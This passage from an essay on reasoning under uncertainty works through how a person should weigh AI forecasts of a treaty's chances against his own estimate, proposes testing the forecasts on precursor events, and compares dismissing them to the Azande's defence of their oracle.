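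Doubts about the systems should also make him less certain rather than return him to his original opinion, since nobody has tested his own judgment on unprecedented treaties either. Suppose he originally gave the treaty a 15% chance and the AI forecasts put it at 2%. If he thinks there is a 70% chance that the forecasts are about right and a 30% chance that they are worthless on this question, his new estimate should be about 6% (0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 15%). To stay at 15%, he would have to be sure that the forecasts were worthless.

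He could also test whether the systems are bad at this kind of question. He could list steps that would probably come before a treaty, such as the two governments funding joint research on verification by a particular date, and have both the AI systems and the treaty's supporters forecast each one. If the supporters did better, he would have evidence for his reply. If the systems did better and he still treated the treaty as a special case, his reply would start to look like a secondary elaboration, the kind of excuse the Azande used to protect their faith in an oracle. He would be protecting his faith in his own view instead, but either kind of excuse can survive any number of failures. The treaty question, as he reports it, also has no deadline, so the supporters could never be proved wrong.

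Alexander may not have needed to reject the forecasts. A campaign for a treaty with a 2% chance can be worthwhile if the treaty would do enough good and the campaign improves its chances enough. To judge that, the campaigners need to know the treaty's chances both with and without their work, but Alexander asked the systems for only one number.
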